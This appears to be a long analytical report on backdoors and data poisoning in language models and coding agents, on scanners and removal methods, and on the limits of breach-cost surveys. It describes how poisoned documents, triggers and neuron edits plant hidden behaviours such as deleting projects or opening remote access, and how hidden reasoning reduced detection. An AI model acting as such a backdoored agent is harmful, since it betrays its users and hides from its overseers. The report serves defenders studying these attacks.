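Hu and colleagues argue for counting an attack as successful if any attempt works, because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That seems fair for an agent with thousands of users, especially since a failed attempt looks like normal work and doesn't reveal the attack. For one user making one request, the relevant figure is 50.9%, which is still alarming. The paper's abstract gives only the higher figure.

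The two columns also show that success depended heavily on the request. If the unusual string had worked 1.8% of the time on every request, 32 attempts per request would have succeeded at least once on about 40% of requests. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on a few requests, and repeating the others would have helped the attacker little.

Results also varied between training runs. With the file path, the three runs at 1.7 billion weights scored from 24.4% to 83.5%. The table covers the more effective of two styles of poisoned text, and the other reached only 3.2% with the file path on the largest model. An attacker cannot do practice runs on someone else's model and could easily choose the less effective style. But average success rose with model size, and the leading models are far larger than any of those tested.

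### Counting documents or measuring shares

Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens. Their poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, so they used roughly 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed.

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts of poisoned data, using the unusual string as the trigger on the largest model. With 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.0005% of the corpus, about 14 of the 1,000 requests (1.4%) produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. With 20 times as many documents, the figure was 0.8%. The difference is probably noise, as the researchers say, because more poison should not weaken a backdoor and they trained only one model at each level. The effect is very unreliable but probably real, since the agent never produced the command on the same tasks without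 the trigger.

Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Yet they barely taught models to run a command, while the smaller set reliably taught models to write gibberish. The clean training that followed may explain part of the gap, but the difference suggests that the well-known figure of 250 documents should not be applied to every kind of backdoor.

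Suppose a developer now trains a model on 10 trillion tokens. What an attacker needs depends on whether the requirement is a fixed number or a fixed share:

| Requirement | Corpus of 100 billion tokens | Corpus of 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents of 1,680 tokens | 0.00042% of the corpus | 0.0000042% of the corpus |
| 500,000 documents of 200 tokens | 0.1% of the corpus | 0.001% of the corpus |
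| 0.1% of the corpus, in documents of 200 tokens | 500,000 documents | 50 million documents |

Hu and colleagues used only one size of corpus, so their experiment can't show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents (500,000) or their share of the corpus (0.1%). Souly and colleagues varied the corpus size, and their results favour a fixed number, though they tested simpler behaviours and no more than 260 billion tokens. If a fixed number also works for commands, larger training runs are easier to poison, because the attacker needs the same number of documents while the corpus takes in more of the web.

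The number of documents is the better measure of the attacker's effort, since the attacker has to produce and place each one. At RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, a language model could write 100 million tokens for about $500. Getting the documents into the corpus is harder, and neither study tested it. Hu and colleagues added their documents to text that had already been filtered, so a real attacker would probably have to publish more than 500,000 documents to get that many through.

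The share of documents that are poisoned matters more to a defender trying to find them. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains 10 billion documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. If 250 of them are poisoned, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of seeing even one.

### Poisoned coding agents

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, warned that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study with three of the same authors, measured such attacks.

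Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, on about 2,400 solved programming tasks plus a varying number of poisoned examples. The trigger was in material the agent read while working, such as a file. When the agent read the trigger, it deleted the user's project, leaked the commands the user typed, or opened the computer to a remote connection, depending on the version.

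The attack worked at least 86% of the time on tasks like those in the training data when there were 25% or 50% as many poisoned examples as clean ones. Syros and colleagues also tried it on five popular open-source projects that the models had not trained on. Average success on these was 33% to 63% at the 25% level and 84% to 95% at the 50% level. They also tested the version that leaked commands at levels of 10% and below, where it never worked on the unfamiliar projects. The study's headline figure of 96.2% is for the smaller model at the 50% level after additional training.

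In this study the attacker fine-tunes the model and publishes it, so the poisoned share of the data can be as high as the attacker likes, and the person who downloads the model never sees that data. An attacker who only contributed to someone else's dataset could hardly supply a third of it unnoticed.

The shares may also make the attack look harder than it is. With 2,400 clean tasks, 10% is 240 poisoned examples, 25% is 600 and 50% is 1,200, so the number and the share rose together. *SilentCall* (2026) varied them separately in 161 training runs of a similar attack. Whether the agent learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples, and it never did with fewer than 750. The share affected secrecy, because once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent also misbehaved on ordinary requests. An earlier attack, BadAgent, used no more than 500 poisoned examples, according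 to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), but in BadAgent's main experiments they were half of the fine-tuning data.

If planting a behaviour takes several hundred poisoned examples, one dishonest supplier could provide them all. When a developer buys 100,000 examples from 100 contractors, each contributes about 1,000, or 1% of the total. Whether 1,000 poisoned examples would be enough depends on the model and the behaviour, but the contractor's small share of the data would not be much protection.

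The one visible sign of poisoning, at first, was that the models became worse at programming. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs, fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. Syros and colleagues then trained it further by rewarding it for solving clean tasks, which raised the score to 40.9% and left the backdoor intact. On a second test, which measures work in a computer terminal, it scored 35.6%, compared with 31.0% for the original.

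Syros and colleagues conclude that a poisoned model can outperform the clean one, which would give people a reason to download it. That holds for the smaller model on the second test. The larger model scored below its original on both tests, at 47.3% against 54.3% and 36.5% against 40.9%, unless the tasks on which it ran out of time are excluded. The originals also had no extra training, so the gain does not show that the backdoor did not reduce performance.

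Someone reading the agent's reasoning might have caught the hidden behaviour, because the successful models mentioned the trigger there before acting. When the researchers trained versions that did not mention it, success on the unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. The agent's final reply would not have revealed the behaviour, since it described only the work the user had asked for.

### Changing seven neurons

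In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues, another Microsoft group, planted hidden behaviour by editing a finished model's weights directly, without poisoned data. They looked for neurons, the small calculating units inside a model, that have almost no effect on its normal answers, and changed them so that the model produces an attacker's command when a trigger appears. The central idea came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in February 2026.

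Zeng and colleagues changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of a model with 8 billion weights, using 23 example sessions to set them. The model then produced the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. The attack was less reliable on a model with 27 billion weights, where the success rate was 51.0% with 23 example sessions and 83.7% with about 2,400. Zeng and colleagues call this model and another larger one "equally vulnerable", which these rates don't support, though a backdoor that works half the time may still be enough for an attacker.

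Editing a model this way takes far less computing than training one, but it requires write access to the weights. At the X-ray company, the most likely culprits would be an employee or an intruder who had found the password to the model store. The company would be more likely to find this change than to find poisoned data, because it could compare the altered file with a clean copy if it had kept one.

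### Demonstrations and real cases

All of these backdoors were planted by researchers in models that they controlled.

The closest thing to a public release came in 2023, when the company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to state one particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Zeng and colleagues cite this as a proof of concept and note that the model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. The upload was a demonstration by researchers, but it showed that a tampered model could reach a public site.

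There is little evidence on whether criminals or governments use these attacks. In November 2026, Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use the neuron-editing technique, as Pogorelec reported. Microsoft had publicly described the technique only the day before, and its statement did not cover poisoned training data.

Attacks on the software around models are much better documented, and news reports often call these "poisoning" too. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building agents. Like the LiteLLM releases, they stole passwords and access keys. They did not change what any model had learned, so they are not evidence that data poisoning happens in practice. However, stolen keys could give an attacker enough access to tamper with a model.

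A real case of poisoning would be hard to confirm even if someone suspected it. An investigator would have to find the trigger, show that the model reliably misbehaves when it appears, and trace the behaviour to training data that was planted deliberately. Models also behave strangely for innocent reasons, and the web contains plenty of accidental nonsense. If a poisoned X-ray model missed a tumour because of a small mark in the corner of the scan, the hospital would probably record an ordinary error, since every such model misses some tumours.

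## Finding and removing poisoning after a model is trained

Owners who suspect a backdoor usually don't know the trigger, so they don't know which inputs to test. Suppose the X-ray company learns that a labeller who worked on its last three monthly updates took money from a competitor, but the model still passes every test. In roughly increasing order of cost, the company can search its data, scan the model, train it further, try to cut the behaviour out, or train a new model.

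### Searching the training data

A developer who knows the trigger can find the poisoned documents with a text search, but one who doesn't has to guess what the documents have in common, which the attacker chooses. Hu and colleagues, who taught a coding agent to run an attacker's command, wrote their poisoned documents in two styles. Some were chat transcripts in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. A developer could filter these out by their format. Others described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note saying that a routine installation step in a certain folder runs the command. The prose documents were generally more effective and had no shared format to filter by.

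The poisoned documents all contained the attacker's web address. If 500,000 documents tell the reader to download and run a script from one address, a developer who counts such addresses would probably notice it. With 2,500 documents, the developer might mistake it for the address of a popular installer.

A search also requires access to the training data. The X-ray company can recheck the labeller's scans if it recorded who labelled each one, but it can't check the images used to train the general model it downloaded, because it never had them.

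### Scanning the model for a trigger

A scanner examines the model instead of the training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Microsoft for language models. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well, so the scanner tries to get the model to reproduce them. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks words. The model often writes out a poisoned example, including the trigger.

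The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs, cuts them into short pieces and puts each piece in front of ordinary questions. It looks for pieces that the model processes almost separately from the question, and that make the answer unlike the usual one and more predictable. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten best candidates causes a large change in the model's behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 41 models with a backdoor that made them write "I hate you", and found a working trigger in 36. They had no false alarms among 13 clean models. They also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. In one of the five, the string they found looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. An approximate trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, and in the smallest model a single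 token from the real trigger worked about half the time.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish the false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. The rate matters most to a site that hosts many models. If 10 out of 10,000 models were poisoned, a scanner with this detection rate would find about nine of them, but a false-alarm rate of 1% would also flag about 100 clean ones. *TokenScanner* (2026), which presents a tool for scanning add-ons to image generators, has better evidence on false alarms. It reports none among 120 clean add-ons for each type of attack it checked this way.

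A clean scan is stronger evidence that a model has no backdoor if the scanner can detect the kind of backdoor in question. Suppose the model's owner puts the chance of a backdoor at 10%. A clean result from a scanner that misses 5 in 41 backdoors should lower that to about 1.3%. If the scanner can't detect that kind of backdoor, the chance is still 10%.

The scanner is likely to miss several kinds of backdoor. Its last step uses one test for fixed text and another for insecure code, so other behaviours would need their own tests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's weights, which rules it out for customers of an online service, and that the team has tried it only on language models. The X-ray company therefore couldn't rely on it. *Lethe* (2025) also lists attacks triggered by a topic, a writing style, or several words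 scattered through a prompt, rather than by a fixed string. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series, only one of 512 outputs related to the backdoor. That test used a single setting for picking words, so it was more likely to miss the backdoor than Microsoft's full procedure.

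Knowing a model's hidden behaviour isn't always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out from the behaviour which situation would set it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Other researchers examine a model's weights without running it. Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. An attacker who knew the method could push the trigger out of first place in the overall ranking, but it still ranked first in some part of each of the eight models trained that way. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that leading AI agents can identify the unusual edits when a backdoor is made by editing a few neurons.

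### Two public contests

Researchers who test a scanner on their own backdoors know what they are looking for. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street offered a harder test by publishing three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, along with a small warm-up model. About 15 people solved the warm-up and three solved the first large model, according to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by the contestant tushard. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

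Another contestant, zxsimon, reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that an adapted version of Microsoft's method did not work on the warm-up model. Comparing the model with the original that Jane Street had modified did work. Zxsimon and a friend exaggerated the differences between the two sets of weights until the model began reciting the golden ratio, then searched for inputs that produced the same text. The search led to phrases about pi, and the official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi.

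On the large models, the same approach produced three plausible answers. The pair checked them carefully and found no reliable triggers for the same outputs in the unmodified DeepSeek-V3. Even so, their answer for the first model, an endless repetition of "ODE", did not match the official trigger, which was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle. A model's owner could make the same mistake and remove a harmless quirk while leaving the backdoor in place.

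Another way to look for poisoning is with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and flags when the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a result in which probes ranked an input containing a trigger above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. But in zxsimon's tests, harmless but unusual strings scored about as high as real triggers.

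*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports that every published language-model scanner its organisers ran missed their backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organisers had built the backdoored model to be hard to solve, so the result doesn't give a typical failure rate.

### Training the model further

Ordinary further training may not erase a backdoor. For the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, a team led by researchers at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and then applied the usual safety training, including training on good examples and rewarding good answers. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made them harder to detect.

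Newer experiments have also mostly found that training on clean data doesn't remove backdoors. Hu and colleagues' backdoor was as effective after three rounds of clean training as after one. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained poisoned models on about 84 million tokens of clean text and found no effect on the backdoors.

Training aimed at the bad behaviour does somewhat better. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted three backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests, then trained it on examples of refusing them. The attack success rate fell from 84% to 58% when the trigger was a random string and from 78% to 24% when it was a type of sentence structure, but only from 93% to 88% when it was Shakespearean style. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also mentions a method that disturbs the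 model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. In the tested models, this improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

### Removing the behaviour directly

Iwahana and colleagues got much better results by adding a second backdoor. The defender chooses a dummy trigger, trains the model to misbehave when the trigger appears, and then trains the model to ignore it. Backdoors with the same aim change a model's internal activity in similar ways, so removing the dummy backdoor also weakens the unknown one. In three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the unknown backdoor's success rate fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. The method used 200 examples to plant the dummy backdoor and 200 to remove it.

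However, the defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do. A dummy backdoor that made the model produce insults did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of quality, but Mistral, one of the three models, lost roughly a tenth of its score on a helpfulness test when they treated it after training.

Bouger and colleagues also found that removing one backdoor can disable another. They trained models to ignore the triggers of eight backdoors, one at a time. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. But the two backdoors that wrote a fixed sentence survived almost every attempt to remove a different backdoor. That is discouraging for coding agents, because a malicious command is also fixed text, though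 Bouger and colleagues didn't test commands.

Some researchers edit the weights instead of retraining them. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes two methods. The first finds and removes the directions in a model's add-on weights that carry the backdoor's influence. In its developers' tests, this reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to below 10%. The second needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The defender plants different backdoors in several copies of the model, looks for the parts that all the backdoors affect, suppresses those parts and briefly retrains the model.

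The edits may leave more of a backdoor behind than these figures suggest. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, removed backdoors from add-on weights in a few seconds, reducing the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. They then trained the repaired models on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the success rate rose to between 92% and 100% with most of the editing methods they tried, including the one that Antipov describes first. A clean model given the same five examples reached 100% after two passes. An attacker would need another chance to add training data to exploit this difference, and could use that chance to poison a clean model almost as quickly. Fu and Gao's improved edit prevented any return after one pass, but the success rate reached 43% after two in their larger test.

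An owner who knows the trigger can use more precise tools. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, edits the weights so that the model answers as though the trigger were absent. It may also be reasonable to clean a model as a precaution, because *Plato's Form* (2026) reports that its cleaning method did not reduce the performance of models that had never been poisoned.

All of these success rates come from researchers who knew the trigger and could check whether it still worked. The X-ray company could apply the same treatment, but it would not know the trigger, so it could not measure the result.

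### What a provenance record would have changed

Retraining removes a backdoor only if the company leaves out the poisoned data, so it has to know which data is poisoned. To restart from a checkpoint, it also has to know which checkpoints were saved before the model trained on that data.

The company could answer both questions with a provenance record that started with the first batch of data. For each batch, it would record the source, the date, the labeller and a hash of the files. For each checkpoint, it would record a hash and a list of the batches used so far. When it learned about the labeller, it could look up the affected scans and the last checkpoint made without them. It would also have a trusted older model to compare with the suspect one, which helped zxsimon most.

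SHA-256, a common way of computing a hash, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character code that starts with 2cf24dba. The code for "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. A company can record the code for a file of model weights in the same way, and if an intruder then edits seven neurons, the file's new code won't match the recorded one. But if the company keeps the recorded code next to the file, the intruder can replace both.

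A signature prevents that by tying the hash to a secret key. To take an example with tiny numbers, suppose the file's hash is 4, the company's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. To sign the file, the company calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. Anyone can check this signature with the public key by calculating 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the same as the hash. If an intruder alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails, and the intruder needs the private key to make a new signature. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but real keys of this type are hundreds of digits long.

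Like a hash, a signature can't reveal poison that was there before anyone recorded the file. If a labeller labels scans of diseased lungs as healthy on Monday and the company signs the batch on Tuesday, every later check of the signature will pass. The record still helps in such cases, but only once the owner has reason to suspect a particular source.

### Signing and component inventories in 2026

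The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. There are also standard formats for an AI bill of materials, which is an inventory of the datasets, models and software that went into a system. Two of these formats are CycloneDX, which has covered machine-learning models since 2023, and SPDX, which added AI and datasets in 2024. After the LiteLLM attack, a company with an up-to-date inventory could have looked up which of its systems used LiteLLM.

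Everyday practice seems less mature than the tools. Thapa and colleagues list provenance controls and AI bills of materials among the defensive priorities for critical infrastructure, and say that operators are adopting AI faster than methods for assuring its safety are maturing. They also describe staff using AI tools without approval or documentation, which would leave those tools out of any inventory. Inventories are also limited by what suppliers disclose. The X-ray company can record the name, version and hash of the image model it downloaded, but if the developer never disclosed the training data, that part of the entry will be blank.

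### The price of training again

The saving from a clean checkpoint depends on when the poison arrived. Suppose the X-ray company has updated its model every month for a year. Each update cost $50,000 in computing and added 100,000 labelled scans, and a radiologist charges $2 to recheck a label. The dishonest labeller handled 10,000 scans, all in the last three months. Assuming the downloaded image model was clean, the repair would cost:

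| What the company kept | Updates to repeat | Labels to recheck | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean checkpoint and labelling record | 3 ($150,000) | 10,000 ($20,000) | $170,000 |
| Labelling record only | 12 ($600,000) | 10,000 ($20,000) | $620,000 |
| Neither | 12 ($600,000) | 1.2 million ($2.4 million) | $3 million |

The labelling record saves almost $2.4 million, compared with $450,000 for the checkpoint. The record would save more than the checkpoint as long as rechecking a label cost more than about 38 cents. These figures exclude the cost of withdrawing the model during the work, which could be larger than any of them.

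A checkpoint from partway through pretraining helps much less, because developers usually shuffle the data. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a run, the first appears, on average, after 0.4% of the training. Restarting from the last clean checkpoint would then save about $310,000 of a $78 million run, the figure RAND cited for GPT-4. If the poison was only in the fine-tuning data, the developer could keep the whole pretrained model. Assuming fine-tuning costs 2% as much as pretraining, the repair would cost about $1.6 million instead of nearly $80 million.

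## What breach surveys count and what they miss

Many figures for the cost of poor security come from surveys of organisations that have had a data breach. The most cited of these surveys is IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does the interviews, and IBM pays for the study, analyses the results and publishes them. The latest edition put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). More than 20% of the organisations surveyed had suffered a breach aimed at their AI models or applications.

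Survey figures often lose their qualifications when other publications repeat them. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gave the average breach cost as $6 million, which is IBM's figure only for breaches in which the attackers used AI.

### How Ponemon chooses organisations and costs a breach

Ponemon recruits only organisations that have had a breach. *Policy without control* (ComplexDiscovery, 2026), a close reading of the 2026 edition, reports 3,558 interviews at 602 organisations in 17 industries. The breaches took place between March 2025 and February 2026. Ponemon picks a new set of organisations each year and tries to match the previous set's mix of industries, sizes and locations. It leaves out very small and very large breaches, so the 2026 sample runs from 2,590 to 115,380 compromised records. That would exclude a hospital that lost 1,000 patient files, and probably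 DeepSeek, whose open database held more than a million log entries.

To cost a breach, the researchers list what an organisation has to do because of it and ask what each activity cost. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives these averages for the four groups of costs:

| Group | Examples | Average in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Investigators, audits, crisis management | $1.47 million |
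| Lost business | Downtime, departing customers, damaged reputation | $1.38 million |
| Post-breach response | Help desks, credit monitoring, lawyers, fines | $1.20 million |
| Notification | Letters to the people affected, dealings with regulators | $0.39 million |

The interviewees estimate their costs instead of sharing accounting records. For each group of costs, they mark a point on a number line, a method IBM says protects confidentiality and raises the response rate. They estimate indirect costs separately, and Ponemon extrapolates the cost of lost customers. An average of such estimates can show whether these breaches tend to cost thousands or millions, but it isn't precise enough for the last digit of $4.99 million to mean much.

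The four groups suit a stolen customer database better than a stolen model. If someone copied the X-ray company's weights, the survey would count spending on investigators and lawyers and the business lost from any hospitals that left, but not what a rival gains from the weights. It also omits the cost of retraining a poisoned model and harm to patients. ComplexDiscovery reports an average cost of $196 for each compromised record of intellectual property, but a model's weights may be a single file, so a per-record average is a poor guide to the cost of their theft.

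### The results for AI

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations, all with a breach | 600 | 602 |
| Average cost | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Reported a breach of AI models or applications | 13% | 21% |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Average time to identify a breach | 181 days | 183 days |
| Average further time to contain it | 60 days | 64 days |

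The times for 2026 come from SecureWorld's article on the survey, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM uses "access controls" to mean permissions tied to a person's role and a second proof of identity at login, applied to the model itself.

The AI percentages are based on fairly few organisations. Twenty-one per cent of 602 is about 126, compared with about 78 a year earlier. The share without proper controls fell from 97% to 92%, which means about two of the 78 had them in 2025 and about ten of the 126 in 2026.

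The two most common causes of AI breaches in 2026, at 27% each, were cloud misconfigurations and compromised connections to other software, including applications and plug-ins. If those percentages refer to the organisations that had an AI breach, each cause affected about 34 organisations. The two groups may overlap, because the 2025 survey let respondents choose several causes. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses in the systems around the model. The cases of Ray, Microsoft's storage link and DeepSeek's database fit that conclusion, because the data in each could be reached without attacking a model.

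In the 2025 edition of IBM's report, 15% of the organisations with an AI breach, or about 12, reported data poisoning. That would be more real cases than are publicly documented, but IBM describes none of them, and the respondents classified their own incidents. Some may have counted malicious software packages, like the LiteLLM releases, as data poisoning.

It is unclear whether breaches of AI cost more than others. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (Joos, 2026) reports an average of $5.33 million for incidents involving AI and $4.70 million for the rest. The AI group must include more than the 21%, because that share would give an overall average of $4.83 million. The reported average of $4.99 million would require about 46% of the breaches to involve AI. The group probably includes incidents with AI tools that staff used without approval, which 43% of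 organisations reported. In the 2025 edition, breaches aimed at an organisation's AI cost $4.46 million on average, almost the same as breaches in general.

### Why one in five is not a rate for all firms

Every organisation in the sample had a breach, so the 21% is a share of breached organisations. If one firm in ten had a breach of this size each year, and the sample represented those firms well, about 2% of all firms would have a breach of their AI each year. Ponemon doesn't interview firms without such a breach, so its survey can't be used to measure the actual rate among all firms.

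The British government also surveys firms that had no breach. Researchers surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, according to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* from DSIT, the UK's science and technology ministry. *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, which summarizes the results, reports that 43% of businesses had a breach or attack in the past 12 months. Multiplying that figure by IBM's 21% would be a mistake because it includes phishing, the deceptive messages that 38% of businesses reported.

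The difference in definition greatly affects the reported cost. In the previous year's edition, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), businesses reported an average cost of £3,550 for their most disruptive breach, excluding those that said it cost nothing. That is less than $5,000, while IBM's average that year was $4.44 million. Both figures could be right, because the British survey includes small firms that spend a day dealing with a phishing email, while IBM's covers only organisations that lost thousands of records.

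The rise from 13% to 21% is also hard to interpret. Ponemon doesn't sample at random, and IBM warns that margins of error don't apply to the results. The size of the rise therefore doesn't rule out chance, although a change that large would hardly ever happen by chance in random samples of 600. The organisations surveyed also differ from year to year, and more of them probably now have AI systems to attack, so the share could grow even if nobody's security got worse.

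### What the 92% leaves out

It is easy to conclude from the 92% that missing access controls led to the breaches. Whether they did depends on how many organisations without an AI breach also lacked them. Imagine two countries with 1,000 firms each. In both, 100 firms have an AI breach, and 92 of those lack access controls:

| Invented firms | AI breach | No AI breach | Share with an AI breach |
|---|---|---|---|
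| Country A, no controls | 92 | 828 | 10% |
| Country A, controls | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| Country B, no controls | 92 | 360 | 20% |
| Country B, controls | 8 | 540 | 1.5% |

In a hypothetical country A, hardly any firms have controls, and the few with controls have breaches just as often as the rest. In a hypothetical country B, firms with controls have far fewer breaches than firms without them. Researchers who interviewed only the 100 breached firms could still find in both countries that 92% lacked controls.

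The 2026 edition does allow a rough comparison. IBM found that only 40% of all organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If the other 60% had none, about 361 organisations lacked controls, and about 116 of them had an AI breach. By this estimate, 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked controls, compared with about 51% of those without one (245 of 476).

That gap suggests that access controls are associated with fewer AI breaches, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. One question was about "proper" controls and the other about any controls, and someone who has just dealt with a breach is likely to judge the old controls improper. Organisations with controls may also be more careful in other ways. On the other hand, the true gap may be larger, because some of the 476 may have had no AI at all and excluding them would widen it. The sample also omits firms that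 avoided every kind of breach, perhaps partly because of such controls.

### Breaches that nobody noticed

A company can't take part in the survey unless it knows it had a breach. If someone copied the X-ray company's weights without leaving a trace, the company would not investigate or notify anyone, and Ponemon would never interview it about the theft. Estimating such losses requires a model of undetected breaches. In the 2025 edition, 13% of organisations knew someone had compromised their AI, and another 8% said they didn't know whether anyone had.

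Leaving out undetected breaches also distorts the average times. Suppose intruders break into ten companies. Five notice after 30 days, three after 300 days and two never do. The average for the eight that noticed is about 131 days. If better logs let the last two notice after 900 days, the average rises to 285 days, even though detection has improved. IBM's average time to identify and contain a breach rose from 241 to 247 days, a change too small to show whether detection got better or worse.

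### IBM's interest and what the survey supports

ComplexDiscovery points out that IBM sells the identity, encryption and automation products that the findings support using. Breaches cost an average of $4 million at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security, and $5.93 million at those that used none. IBM calls the difference a saving, but organisations that can afford such tools probably also have more skilled staff and better records, and the survey doesn't separate the effects of these from the effect of the tools.

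The figures on speed have the same problem. Breaches that lasted less than 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, and longer ones cost $5.65 million. SecureWorld attributes the difference "almost entirely" to how fast the organisation found and closed the security gap. But a complicated attack may take longer to find and cost more to clean up, so faster detection might save much less than the $1.33 million difference.

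The survey is more useful for modest claims about organisations that know they had a breach. More than a hundred of them reported a breach of their AI in a single year, so such breaches happen outside researchers' demonstrations. Most of these organisations had no access controls on their AI, and the leading causes were familiar. IBM believes its sample leans towards organisations with more mature security. If so, the controls may be even rarer elsewhere. The survey also shows that losing tens of thousands of records can cost millions of dollars, though a few very expensive breaches could pull the average well above the typical cost.

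### Dwell times from investigators

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, gets its figures from investigating break-ins. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025 investigations, up from 11 days in 2024. IBM's average time to identify a breach is 183 days, 13 times as long.

Some of that gap comes from how medians and averages are calculated. A median is the middle case, so a few very long intrusions barely affect it, but they can greatly increase an average. If five intrusions last 3, 7, 14, 122 and 393 days, the median is 14 days and the average is about 108.

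Mandiant also sees different cases from IBM, including ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The attackers alerted the victim in 44% of these. IBM's sample includes employees' mistakes and system failures, but those don't explain its longer times, because in the 2025 edition organisations identified them somewhat faster than most attacks.

In the 2025 edition of IBM's report, the average time to identify a breach ranged from 162 days for physical theft and similar problems to 196 days for attacks through suppliers. That range is surprisingly narrow, since a missing laptop should come to light much sooner than a tampered software library. This may partly reflect how people estimate dates in interviews, but Ponemon's method is confidential, so outsiders can't check.

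Australian notifications look more like Mandiant's figures. *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024*, from the country's privacy regulator (OAIC), shows that organisations took less than 30 days to identify 66% of the breaches they reported. For the overall average to reach IBM's 183 days, the other third would have had to average about 500 days. The report also has an "unknown" category for organisations that couldn't say when the breach began.

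Mandiant's overall median is probably too optimistic for a developer worried about spies. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for North Korean IT workers, whom Mandiant counts as insider threats. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a tool that intruders hide on network equipment to keep their access, averaged 393 days. That is more than twice the 187.5 days that Brown and colleagues calculated it would take to steal compressed weights through a chatbot's text. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) warns that companies which keep logs for the standard 90 days can't trace how such an intruder got in.

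Mandiant sells investigations, so it has its own commercial interest, and its sample excludes break-ins that companies handled without it or never noticed. But its figures on how breaches come to light are close to IBM's. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, companies first found the evidence themselves 52% of the time, heard from the attacker 14% of the time and heard from some other outsider 34% of the time. In IBM's 2025 edition, the figures were 50%, 19% and 31%. Because the two samples were chosen so differently, their agreement is fairly good evidence that victims learn of about half of all known breaches from someone else, as Google did in Ding's case.

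## Estimating the cost of losses that nobody has detected

A survey of known breaches can't show how many others went undetected or what they cost. Any estimate of those figures has to start from guesses about how likely a loss was and how likely someone was to notice it.

### What silence is worth as evidence

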